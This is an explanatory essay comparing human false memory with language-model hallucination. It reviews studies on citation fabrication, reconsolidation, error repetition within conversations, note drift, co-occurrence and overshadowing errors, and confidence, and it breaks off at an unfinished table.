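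The word search has an advantage on this benchmark because the test counts a text as a source if it states the fact. It would lose that advantage on a hallucination, since there may be no such text. If no training text says that the novelist was born in Truro, a word search would return whatever mentions both her and the town. An influence method might instead find reviews that call her a Cornish writer but never mention her birth. Those reviews could be the real cause of the error, much as "bed" and "tired" cause a false memory of "sleep", but the benchmark would not count them as sources.

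This kind of tracing gives information to an investigator who has the training texts and can run the computations, but it gives the model nothing to use while it answers. Similarly, a biographer with someone's library records may know better than that person did where an idea came from, but the records don't improve the person's own memory.

### Why a citation from memory is another claim

Suppose a user asks the model where it learned that the novelist was born in Truro. Without search, it might name an obituary in a Cornish newspaper and give a date. It generates this citation the same way it generated the birthplace, one probable token after another, without checking whether the obituary exists. The citation seems to confirm the birthplace but isn't independent evidence for it, because the erroneous "Truro" already in the context window makes a Cornish newspaper more probable.

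Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots fabricated 86% and up to 91.4% of their references. Of the real references in such studies, 24–46% were misattributed. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models. More recently, Naboulsi found that asking for sources can itself increase fabrication, which suggests that the problem persists.

A person who says "I read it in the paper" is also making an inference that could be wrong, but they can usually draw on some memory of reading it. When nothing comes to mind, they can say they don't know where they heard it. The experiments on ordinary models have found only faint traces of order and exposure, none of which identifies a document. A model that says it can't identify the source of its answer is therefore usually more accurate than one that names a source.

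Restricting a model to the titles of real documents, as Khalifa and Huang and their colleagues did, stops it from citing invented sources but not wrong ones. A librarian would still have to open the cited document to check that it supports the claim.

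## What repeated questioning does to people and to models

Asking a person the same question again can affect what they say later, and on one theory it can alter the stored memory itself. Asking a language model again does not change its weights, so the proposed difference, that questioning can change memory in people but not in models, holds for the knowledge stored in those weights. But a model's earlier answers do affect its later ones in the same conversation, and some assistants keep notes that change with use.

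### Reconsolidation in rats and people

The traditional view is that a new memory is fragile for a limited time and then becomes fixed. According to reconsolidation theory, recalling a memory makes it fragile again until the brain re-stores it.

The best-known evidence comes from Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with foot shocks. A day later they played the tone alone as a reminder, then injected the rats' amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The next day, these rats froze less at the tone than rats that had received an injection without the drug. Rats that got the drug without the reminder kept their fear. The drug also reduced freezing when the reminder came 14 days after the shocks,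 but not when the injection came six hours after the reminder. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* traces the first report of such an effect to 1968.

Researchers can't do this to people, so they usually remind them of something they learned earlier and then give them something new to learn. In *Reconsolidation of episodic memories* (2007), Hupbach, Gomez and colleagues had students learn twenty objects that an experimenter took from a bag and put in a blue basket. Two days later, the experimenter showed twelve students the empty basket and asked what they had done with it, but stopped anyone who began to name the objects. These students then learned twenty new objects. Another twelve learned the new objects without a reminder, in a different room and from a different experimenter.

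After two more days, all the students tried to recall the first list. The reminder group recalled about as many objects from that list as the others, but also named many from the second list, which the others rarely did. In a follow-up experiment that tested students immediately after the second list, the reminder had no such effect. In another experiment, students recalled the second list instead, and the reminder group named only about one object from the first. Hupbach and colleagues argue that students who had merely confused the lists would have made errors in both directions.

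This is a good argument against simple confusion, but the reminder group had also learned both lists in the same room with the same experimenter. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found that new material entered an old memory only when people's mood was the same in every session, which suggests that matching conditions matter more than reconsolidation. *Parameters of Memory Reconsolidation* reports apparent updating without a reminder when people learned the new material incidentally, and suggests one explanation is that they misremembered its source.

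The replication record is also weak. *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* (Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, 2016) reports four close replications of a different experiment, by Walker and colleagues (2003), in which people learned to tap a sequence of digits such as 41342. In the original, people who practised the old sequence just before learning a new one lost about 57% of their accuracy on the old one by the next day. In the replications, with 64 people, the loss was under 1%. These accuracy results were nearly six times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. With the original experiment included, the results were only about twice as likely.

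Hardwicke and colleagues then ran three experiments with sequences like phone numbers and passwords. Later, people who had recalled the old sequence before learning a new one scored 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect recall, compared with 0.49 for people who had not recalled it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction.

van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, also failed to replicate an earlier result, this time with pictures and 96 participants, and *Metamemory ratings predict long-term changes in reactivated episodic memories* reports no average effect on memory for a film. On the other side, Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, found that people who learned a story right after recalling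 neutral experiences from their lives remembered those experiences less well a week later. Learning the story without recalling them first had no effect. None of these studies repeated the basket experiment. Reconsolidation in people therefore remains a possible mechanism whose effects are hard to reproduce, and it is a poor foundation for a contrast with models.

### How recall changes later recall

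The effect of recall on later recall is much better established, and it doesn't depend on reconsolidation. Recalling something generally makes it easier to recall again. In *Post-retrieval Distortions of Self-Referential Negative Memory*, people who recalled material without learning anything new afterwards remembered it better later, whereas recall followed by new material increased false recall.

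Trying to recall something can strengthen errors as well as accurate memories. In Roediger and McDermott's second experiment, students tried to recall some word lists and did arithmetic after hearing others. They later accepted more studied words and more critical lures for the lists they had tried to recall. Someone who writes down the lure "sleep" during recall has now seen the word, and may later mistake that for having heard it on the list. Bartlett's participants gradually reshaped a folktale to fit their own culture as they retold it, but time also passed between retellings, so repetition may not be the only cause.

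Repeated questioning doesn't always make recall less accurate. Hupbach and colleagues asked students to recall the first list four times in about fifteen minutes. The students named more of the right objects over the four attempts, and the number of wrong ones did not reliably change. Information an interviewer adds between questions may do more harm than the repetition. In Elizabeth Loftus's misinformation experiments, people who saw a stop sign in a slide show and were then asked a question that mentioned a yield sign often reported a yield sign later. Psychologists still disagree about whether the question alters the original memory or fills a gap in it.

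### Fresh conversations as independent samples

A model's answer depends on its weights, the text in the context window and a random draw. When two new conversations open with the same question, only the draw differs, so the first answer has no effect on the second.

Suppose the model answers "Truro" in 60% of fresh conversations and "Leeds" in the other 40%. For any number of earlier conversations,

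P(nth answer is Truro | all earlier answers) = P(Truro) = 0.6

Nine wrong answers in other conversations don't change the chance that the tenth is wrong, even if the user corrected each one. Taking the most common answer doesn't help here either. The wrong answer, "Truro", is the most common one 68% of the time with five conversations and about 98% of the time with 101, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer.

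Language models often give consistent answers to a repeated question, but consistency does not show that an answer is correct. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five recent models 270 questions ten times each and found that the ten answers mostly supported one another for between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions, depending on the model. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) repeated questions from a Japanese dietitians' examination in ten separate sessions and found that two of the four assistants tended to give the same answer whether it was right or wrong. Disagreement among a model's repeated answers is more informative than agreement, and researchers use it to detect errors.

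Answers from separate conversations are independent samples only if the conversations start from the same text and use the same model. An assistant may add saved notes about the user or web search results to a conversation, and a developer may replace the model between conversations.

### Errors that build up within a conversation

If the user asks again in the same conversation, the first answer is now part of the text the model continues. Suppose that the model repeats "Truro" 90% of the time after having written it, and gives "Truro" only 20% of the time after having written "Leeds". The second answer is then wrong in

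0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

of conversations, which is hardly different from 0.6. But both answers are wrong in 54% of conversations, compared with 36% if they were independent. The user sees more agreement without getting more accuracy. The conditional figures are invented, but experiments support the general pattern.

The closest test is in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). A model answered a question, received advice and answered again. It changed its answer 17.2% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 33.2% when the researchers hid it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from whether the model could see its first answer.

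*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after placing randomly chosen wrong answers earlier in the conversation. Over 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. Each question has three wrong options, so a single planted answer would match about a third of wrong choices by chance, and several different ones would match more. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even an incorrect one. Telling a model that an answer is wrong may not remove its influence. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a failed attempt biases the next one towards the same errors even when the model recognises that the attempt was wrong.

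A model can also invent support for an answer it has already given. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, when none had. GPT-4 named John P. Hale of New Hampshire as a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania, but in a new session it correctly said that he had attended Bowdoin. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", so they gave an answer before identifying a senator. Across this task and two others, on prime numbers and flight connections, ChatGPT rejected 67% and GPT-4 87% of the false claims they had made to support a wrong answer.

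These checks covered only false claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" could have inflated both figures. Both models are also now old. Still, the example of Hale shows that a model can state a falsehood even when its weights hold the right fact. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the errors about senators.

More recent models still repeat mistakes, but whether they hallucinate more as a conversation continues depends on the task. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in three-turn conversations and required them to cite sources. On law, medicine and research questions, the models hallucinated more often in later turns and repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn. However, most wrong references did not reappear, and the follow-up questions were new and may have been harder. In programming, the models hallucinated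 less often in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower questions.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that in long step-by-step tasks, models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned at length before answering.

People also defend what they have said. A user can remove a model's earlier answer by opening a new conversation, but a witness can't erase the first interview.

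### Notes that change between sessions

Some assistants save notes about past sessions and later put them back into the context window. If the assistant rewrites a note each time it uses it, an error can survive and grow. This is closer to what reconsolidation theory proposes than anything that happens in the model's weights. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a user likes mildly spicy food, but the notes eventually describe them as loving very spicy food. Such drift has now been measured too.

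Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nineteen visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model updated its notes after seeing the correct solution to each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles with its notes available. When it instead wrote notes on all the puzzles in a single update, it still solved every one after fifty rounds.

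In ten repetitions with 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after the first round of note-taking and 38.5% after the tenth. Only the second drop exceeded the normal variation between runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own notes over 400 steps. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their accuracy without notes, GLM 5.2 returned to it, and Claude Sonnet 5 was still eight points above it.

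To find out which part of the process does the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes:

| Permitted changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes only, earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add notes only, earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

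Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier notes raised it by another 20. These figures suggest that rewriting is not the most damaging single step, although the researchers call it that. Much of the drift seems to come from old notes influencing new ones, as an earlier answer influences a later one in a conversation. The notes contained lessons about solving puzzles, so the effect may differ in size for a note about a novelist's birthplace.

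Accurate notes can also lead to wrong answers. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions, and the model got 36 wrong. AI judges attributed 16 of these failures to losing track of information that had changed over time, though human annotators tended to use that label less often. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that saved preferences, such as a concern about cost, distorted models' actions in situations where they didn't apply.

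### Training on a model's own answers

Answers can reach the weights if developers later train on them. One might expect this to entrench the most common answer automatically, but it depends on how they choose the answers. If p(x) is the model's probability for answer x, the average push on the weights from training on its own unselected answers is

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, "Truro" stays at 60%. A small sample rarely matches the average, however. If eight of ten sampled answers happen to be "Truro" and the model fits them exactly, its rate rises to 80%, and the next round starts from there. Over many such rounds the rate wanders until only one answer is left, and that answer is "Truro" in 60% of cases.

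Selection changes a model's answers more quickly. Developers who keep only the majority answer push the model towards "Truro", while those who check the answers against a catalogue push it towards "Leeds". Post-training on judgements of a model's replies is a form of selection, so its effect on a false answer depends on whether the judges notice the error.

### Which interviewing advice carries over

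Advice against leading questions applies to both people and models. "Where was she born?" is better than "Was she born in Truro?", and mentioning her Cornish settings could also push a model towards a Cornish town. Police keep witnesses apart so that one account doesn't influence another, and a user can do the same by asking again in a new conversation without pasting in the earlier answer. The advice to preserve a witness's first statement also applies to saved notes, because an assistant that keeps the original record can return to it if a later summary is wrong.

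Advice to interview witnesses early and not too often doesn't apply to knowledge stored in a model's weights. The weights don't degrade over time or change with questioning, so the hundredth fresh conversation is as good as the first. Within one conversation, though, it is sensible to limit repeated questions.

Interviewers also ask witnesses to picture the scene again, which can help them remember details. A model has no scene to picture, but giving it the opening line of an obituary it has memorised may help it recall details that a direct question does not bring up.

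## Wrong answers traced to association and frequency in the training data

When a language model gets a person's birthplace wrong, it often names a place that appears near the person's name in the training text, a famous place, or the right answer to a similar question. This is the best evidence for the comparison with false memory, because people who falsely remember seeing "sleep" in a list of words like "bed" and "tired" are also misled by association.

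There are two explanations for such errors. The first borrows from the activation/monitoring framework. Each word in the question activates whatever it is linked to, and the answer that collects the most activation wins:

activation(y) = Σ s(w, y)

where s(w, y) is the strength of the link between a word w and a possible answer y, and the sum runs over the words of the question. The second explanation needs only the conditional probability P(y | question), which is how often a text that begins with the question would continue with y. Pretraining rewards a model for estimating exactly this. If novelists usually write about the region they come from, "Truro" is a sensible estimate for a novelist who set both her books in Cornwall, and no misleading link is involved.

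Spreading activation and probability estimation predict different answers only when an association is strong but irrelevant. For example, "Cornwall" activates "Truro" even if a novel's setting is no guide to its author's birthplace, whereas a good probability estimate would not depend on the setting in that case. The two explanations may also describe the same process at different levels, since spreading activation could be a rough way of computing a probability.

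### Answers that often appear with the subject

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model whose training text is public. They had it complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" for facts of 41 kinds. They also counted the training documents in which each subject appeared together with the right answer and with other candidates. Some of the errors look like this:

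| Question | Right answer (documents shared with the subject) | GPT-J's answer (documents shared) |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Where was *La Promesse* made? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. That figure is hard to interpret because Kang and Choi don't say how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would do the same. It also leaves 62% of the errors unexplained. The share was 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appeared with the subject and 0% for facts whose right answer appeared in every document about it. Much of this trend is arithmetic, because a wrong answer can't appear in more of the subject's documents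 than a right answer that appears in all of them.

Where the right answer appeared in about 1% of the documents that mention the subject, GPT-J's wrong answer appeared in 26% of them on average. Few randomly chosen towns would appear that often, although London and France appear in documents on many subjects.

Either activation or probability could explain the wrong answer that Google owns Bell Labs. Documents about computing often mention the two together without saying that one owns the other. This seems to favour activation, because a good estimate of how "Bell Labs is owned by" continues should rank Nokia or an earlier owner above Google. But "Google" is also a common ending for sentences about who owns a technology company, so a model that had learned only that Bell Labs is a technology company would answer "Google" on probability alone.

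Kang and Choi also tried a simple rule that picks the candidate that appears with the subject in the most documents. Given a list of candidates that fit the question, the rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did. But two systems can be equally accurate and make different mistakes, so a more useful test would be whether this rule predicts GPT-J's specific wrong answers better than a rule that picks the most common answer to that kind of question.

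Evidence from inside models suggests that these errors arise in the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that are associated with the subject from those that are not. The associated hallucinations came from the same recall process as correct answers and were more common on popular topics. This fits Roediger and McDermott's view that true and false memories are constructed alike, but it fits the probability explanation equally well, since a model that always estimates probabilities would also use one process for right and wrong answers.

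### Knowledge overshadowing

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered "Kim Jong Un". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce an error in which a dominant fact suppresses a less common one. "North Korea" outweighs "singer", and the model answers as if "singer" were missing from the question.

To measure the effect, they trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, which have no earlier associations. Each sequence had a part shared with many others, a short distinguishing part and an answer. In the popular set the answer was always A, and in the rarer set it was always B. The researchers then counted how often a model answered A when the distinguishing part called for B, and divided this by how often it answered A when A was right. The result, R, grew with the logarithm of the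 imbalance:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here P, the number of popular statements for each rare one, ranged from 2 to 100, and α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. R grew in the same way with model size and with L, the length of the question divided by the length of its distinguishing part. For example, "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" distinguishes it, so L is 7.

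The formula can hold only over a limited range, because no error rate can grow forever. Within that range, the formula fitted to the random sequences predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%. In one of those tasks, a model learned five events with the answer "Dubai" for every one with the answer "Istanbul", and it tended to answer "Dubai" regardless of the event.

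If the model uses only part of the question, conditional probability predicts that errors become more common as P increases. A model that ignored the distinguishing part, and otherwise matched the frequencies in its training data, would answer A in P / (P + 1) of cases, which is 67% at 2 to 1, 83% at 5 to 1 and 99% at 100 to 1. A model that used the whole question would never answer A when B was right. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the error similarly, as a shift from the probability given the whole question towards the probability given the shared part.

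Activation could help explain why the model neglects one word. If six words point to Kim Jong Un and one points to a singer, the model should usually answer Kim Jong Un, and should become more likely to do so as more words point to him. This matches the effect of L. However, a long shared context might also make the important word harder to pick out.

The remedy that Zhang, Li and colleagues propose suggests that the right answer is often partly available. Their method masks words to find the one the model is neglecting, then scores each answer y mainly by

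log P(y | question) − log P(y | question with that word masked)

This penalises answers that the model would have given anyway. On the paper's synthetic questions, it raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters from 20.8% to 46.8%.

They also asked OLMo a few questions. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. An activation account easily explains this last error, because "not" has no strong links to any physicist. But a model estimating probabilities could make the same error, because few texts ask who was not known for relativity and it would have to rely mostly on the affirmative version. Five prompts are too few to show how common such errors are.

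### How often the training text states a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues related models' accuracy on a question to the number of training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the study found that accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size within one family of models.

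A document can mention both the novelist and Leeds without saying that she was born there. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, therefore checked what the documents said. They used nanochat, a family of small models pretrained entirely on a public collection of 97 million web documents. For each of about 14,000 questions from two sets, they searched for the 100 best-matching documents and kept those containing the answer. Another language model then judged whether each passage really answered the question. At least one passage did for 66% of the questions in one set and 71% in the other.

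Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty supporting documents as on questions with one to five. In the two question sets, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion weights gave exact answers to 20% and 11% of the questions with supporting documents, and to 0.8% and 1.5% of the questions for which the researchers found none. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, answered almost nothing correctly and showed no such effect. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the context window, the number of supporting documents had less effect on accuracy.

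These results measure how often answers are right, so they give little support to the comparison with false memory. Nearly any theory of learning predicts that repetition helps, and people also remember repeated facts better. Part of the apparent effect of frequency may also come from other factors. A fact found in fifty documents usually appears in many different wordings, which Allen-Zhu and Li found to matter more than repetition, and it may be easier to guess. A fact's rarity also doesn't predict which wrong answer a model will give, and neither does the bound that Kalai and colleagues derive from facts seen once.

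The effect also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects into three groups by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database. DeepSeek V3.2's claims were right 37% of the time for the least documented group and 48% for the most documented. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy stayed between 43% and 46%, but the model stated fewer than a tenth of the facts it could have about each group, which gave it fewer chances to go wrong on obscure subjects.

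Larger models generally learn rarer facts. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) estimated how popular a subject has to be before a model learns facts about it, and found that this threshold follows a power law in model size across 30 models. This seems to conflict with the finding by Zhang, Li and colleagues that overshadowing increases with model size. The conflict may come from the design of their test, in which rare statements shared most of their words with popular ones. Ordinary text usually gives a model several ways to tell an obscure person from a famous one. A larger model could therefore learn more rare facts overall and still do worse on those that closely resemble a popular fact.

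### Confusing one person with another

The fan experiment showed that facts in the context window interfere with each other when they share a person or a place. Several results suggest that facts in the weights do too, but this is less clear.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois instead of the right answer, Marie de' Medici. The model may have confused the two women because they were successive wives of Henry IV of France. But Marguerite was also the most popular wrong option, with nearly three times Marie's score on a measure based on Wikipedia page views. The model may just have picked the more famous name, as people do when they say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Choosing the most famous name is often a good guess for someone who doesn't know the answer, because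 famous people are the answer to more questions.

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces overshadowing through models' internal circuits and describes how such a confusion could develop. When two facts share a background and one is much more common, the model learns to connect the common subject with the background, then extends that connection to the rare subject. For example, if a famous Cornish novelist's birth in Truro appears often in the training text, a model might learn it as a fact about novelists who set their books in Cornwall and apply it to the obscure one from Leeds.

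The simple models that Miao and Kearns trained also mixed up facts about different films. To isolate the effect of similarity, researchers would have to train models on pairs of invented people, keep the number of mentions fixed and vary how much their lives overlap. The effect of L comes closest to such a test, since it shows what happens when two statements share more words, but those statements were strings of random tokens.

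### Moses on the ark

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", people often answer "two" although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Moses fits the rest of the question well enough that people don't use what they know.

Zhang, Li and colleagues give an example that is close to a Moses question for models. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. GPT-4o correctly answered 0% when a short question said that the cat was dead before it went into the box. When a longer version also listed the other contents of the box, the model answered 50%. Both prompts included the word "dead", but the longer one contained more words from the familiar puzzle. Almost any text with those words gives the chance as 50%, so probability explains the error just as well as activation does.

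Changing the false name would give a better test. If a model ignores the name, it should answer "two" as often for Napoleon as for Moses. If the illusion depends on the links between Moses, Noah and the Bible, the model should answer "two" more often for Moses.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "semantic illusion" more broadly, for any wrong answer that a model corrects when asked the same question differently. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia questions without giving them any documents. When a model gave a wrong answer, they rephrased the question up to thirty times without adding hints, and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation, meaning the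 model lacked the knowledge or could not retrieve it.

With ten rephrasings, 62% of the wrong answers were illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never gave the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once. When one of the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", illusions barely changed, at 64%, while confabulations fell to 4% and uncertain cases rose to 32%. Most of the apparent confabulations therefore depended on the instructions.

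The 62% suggests that models often contain information that a single answer doesn't show, much as people sometimes recall a name only after a different cue. But a single success can easily happen by chance. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in thirty. Answers to similar questions aren't independent, so the true figures would be lower, but some "illusions" must be lucky guesses. On a typical question with this label, Gemma was right in 17% of the rephrasings and Llama in 13%.

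Kim and colleagues answer that the distinction predicts which errors can be fixed. They ran fourteen published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and the seven based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the illusions they detected, compared with 3.9% of the confabulations. This result is useful to developers, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge was present. An answer with a 15% chance of being produced is easier to recover than one with almost no chance, whether it comes from knowledge or a good guess. The difference between absent and unused knowledge may be a matter of degree.

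The sensitivity to wording slightly favours activation over probability estimation as an explanation. Two questions with the same meaning have the same right answer, so a good estimate of that answer shouldn't change much between them. An answer that depends on links from individual words would change whenever the words do. But a poor estimate of probability could be just as unstable.

These illusions also differ from the human one in that the trivia questions contained no planted error like the false name that listeners miss in the Moses question. The models failed to produce an answer they could sometimes give, which is more like an ordinary lapse of recall.

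### Wrong answers written by a person and by a model

If people and models make similar mistakes, a method that detects one kind should also detect the other. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, tested this with 212 questions on subjects such as programming, medicine, finance and history. A non-expert who didn't know the answers responded from memory. Marín then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions, and also took 500 questions from HaluEval, a benchmark with false answers written by ChatGPT.

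The detector was an embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are. It succeeded if it rated the correct answer as more similar to the question than the false answer was. Chance accuracy was 50%. The ranges below cover four embedding models.

| Source of the false answers | Detected | Similarity to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| One person, from memory | 69–78% | 0.72–0.92 |
| Claude, told to write falsehoods | 73–76% | 0.86–0.96 |
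| HaluEval | 88–97% | 0.10–0.78 |

The detection rate was similar for the person's answers and Claude's, but success on HaluEval did not carry over to either. Marín argues that HaluEval's false answers carry traces of the instruction to write something false, which would make them easy to spot. But Claude worked under a similar instruction, and its answers were as hard to detect as the person's, so the instruction alone can't explain the difference. HaluEval's questions and format may matter more, since its false answers were also much less similar to the correct ones.

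Some of the person's mistakes seem to come from association. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, they described the repair of misfolded proteins, a neighbouring topic in molecular biology. When asked about a command that groups the rows of a database, they described splitting a query across several machines. The detector caught 88% of the errors in areas such as general science, where borrowed vocabulary revealed them, but only 57% in technical areas where the wrong answer had the same form as the right one.

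These rates don't show that the person and the model erred in the same way. One writer gave all of the human answers, and answers can be equally hard to detect but differ in content. The person was also guessing on request and Claude was making up falsehoods, which are different from false memory and hallucination.

Marín also tested 817 questions about common misconceptions. The embedding detector did worse than chance on them because the false answers were usually closer in meaning to the question than the true ones. "Sydney" is a similar error, since it fits a question about Australia's capital just as well as "Canberra" does. The result shows that similarity in meaning can favour a false answer. However, people often repeat these misconceptions, so a model could also have learned them as frequent statements.

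### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In most of these studies, the wrong answer was both strongly associated with the question and fairly probable given at least part of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need training data in which association and probability vary independently.

Researchers could invent several thousand novelists, assign each a birthplace from a list of ten towns and a region where their novels are set, and train two small models from scratch. In the first model's training text, half of the novelists who set their novels in Cornwall were born in Truro. In the second model's text, a tenth were, the same share as for novelists who write about any other region. Both texts mention Cornwall and Truro together equally often, because the second includes travel articles that make up the difference. Both texts leave out the birthplaces of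 some novelists who set their novels in Cornwall, and the researchers then ask each model where those novelists were born.

If the models only estimate conditional probability, the first model should answer "Truro" about 50% of the time and the second about 10%. If associative activation also contributes, the second model should exceed 10% by a clear margin, because the travel articles link "Cornwall" to "Truro" even though settings give no information about birthplaces. The researchers should repeat the test throughout training. An excess that disappears with more training would suggest that the model had not yet learned to ignore the setting. People could read a shorter version of the biographies and answer the same questions, which would show whether they make the error too.

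*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) reports that models' middle layers store statistics about which words occur together, while their lower layers store true factual associations. It also describes a training method that makes a model forget the co-occurrence statistics. If that method removed most of the "Truro" answers from the second model and left known birthplaces intact, it would be good evidence that word association had caused the "Truro" answers.

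## What confidence measures in people and in models

When people can't check an answer, they often go by how sure the other person seems, which usually works fairly well. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) describes an experiment from 2001 in which people answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. They were right 89% of the time when their confidence was high, 39% when it was medium and 6% when it was low.

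A person's confidence in a memory depends partly on the experience of remembering and partly on other things. One proposed difference between false memory and hallucination, that a person's confidence reflects this experience while a model's reflects something else, is therefore only partly right. A model's confidence is harder to interpret, because researchers measure it in at least four ways and the results can disagree.

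### What people's confidence reflects

An answer that comes to mind easily tends to feel right, and Butterfield and Metcalfe cite good evidence that this ease is a cause of confidence. Someone who immediately thinks of Sydney when asked for Australia's capital may be confident for that reason alone.

Familiarity with the topic can have the same effect. A person who knows a lot about Canada may feel sure of a wrong answer about its capital because the question brings so much related knowledge to mind. In the 2001 experiment, people tended to be more confident in their wrong answers to easier questions, which probably concerned more familiar topics, though the correlation was only .21.

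People also rely on remembered detail, such as the voice that read out a word. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* reports a study in which people looked at pictures and later tried to recognise them in pairs. Overall, they were right 80% of the time when their confidence was above 75 out of 100, and 61–68% of the time when it was lower. But when they chose a picture without any experience of remembering it, their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

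People can feel that they remember something that never happened. In Roediger and McDermott's experiments, students who accepted a critical lure such as "sleep" said more often than not that they remembered hearing it. Confidence is especially misleading for such lures. In DeSoto and Roediger's *Positive and Negative Correlations Between Confidence and Accuracy for the Same Events* (2014), people studied words from several categories and then took a recognition test. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy for the words they had studied, but the correlation was zero or negative for unstudied words from the same categories.

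Suppose the list contained many birds but neither "robin" nor "heron". People are more likely to falsely recognize "robin", and to feel sure about it, because it is the more typical bird. *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt* (DeSoto, 2011) suggests that false recognition of such common category members may come from errors in source monitoring. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether confidence predicts accuracy at all. *Confidence and memory* (Roediger and DeSoto, 2014) examined this disagreement using the same kind of lists, and the type of test word seems to explain at least part of it.

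The pattern extends to general knowledge. Koriat (2018) ran sixteen experiments with two-choice questions. Confidence was higher for correct answers on questions that most people got right, but higher for wrong answers on questions that most people got wrong. Average confidence was highest on questions that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong. Confidence therefore seems to rise with how compelling people in general find an answer. It usually predicts accuracy because, on a representative set of questions, the compelling answer is usually the right one.

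### How confident errors respond to correction

One might expect a confident error to be hard to correct. In the 2001 experiment, people saw the right answer after each mistake and later took a surprise test on some of the same questions. They wrote down three possible answers and marked the one they thought was right. Butterfield and Metcalfe report these results:

| Confidence in the original error | Right answer marked on retest | Original error among the three answers |
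|---|---|---|
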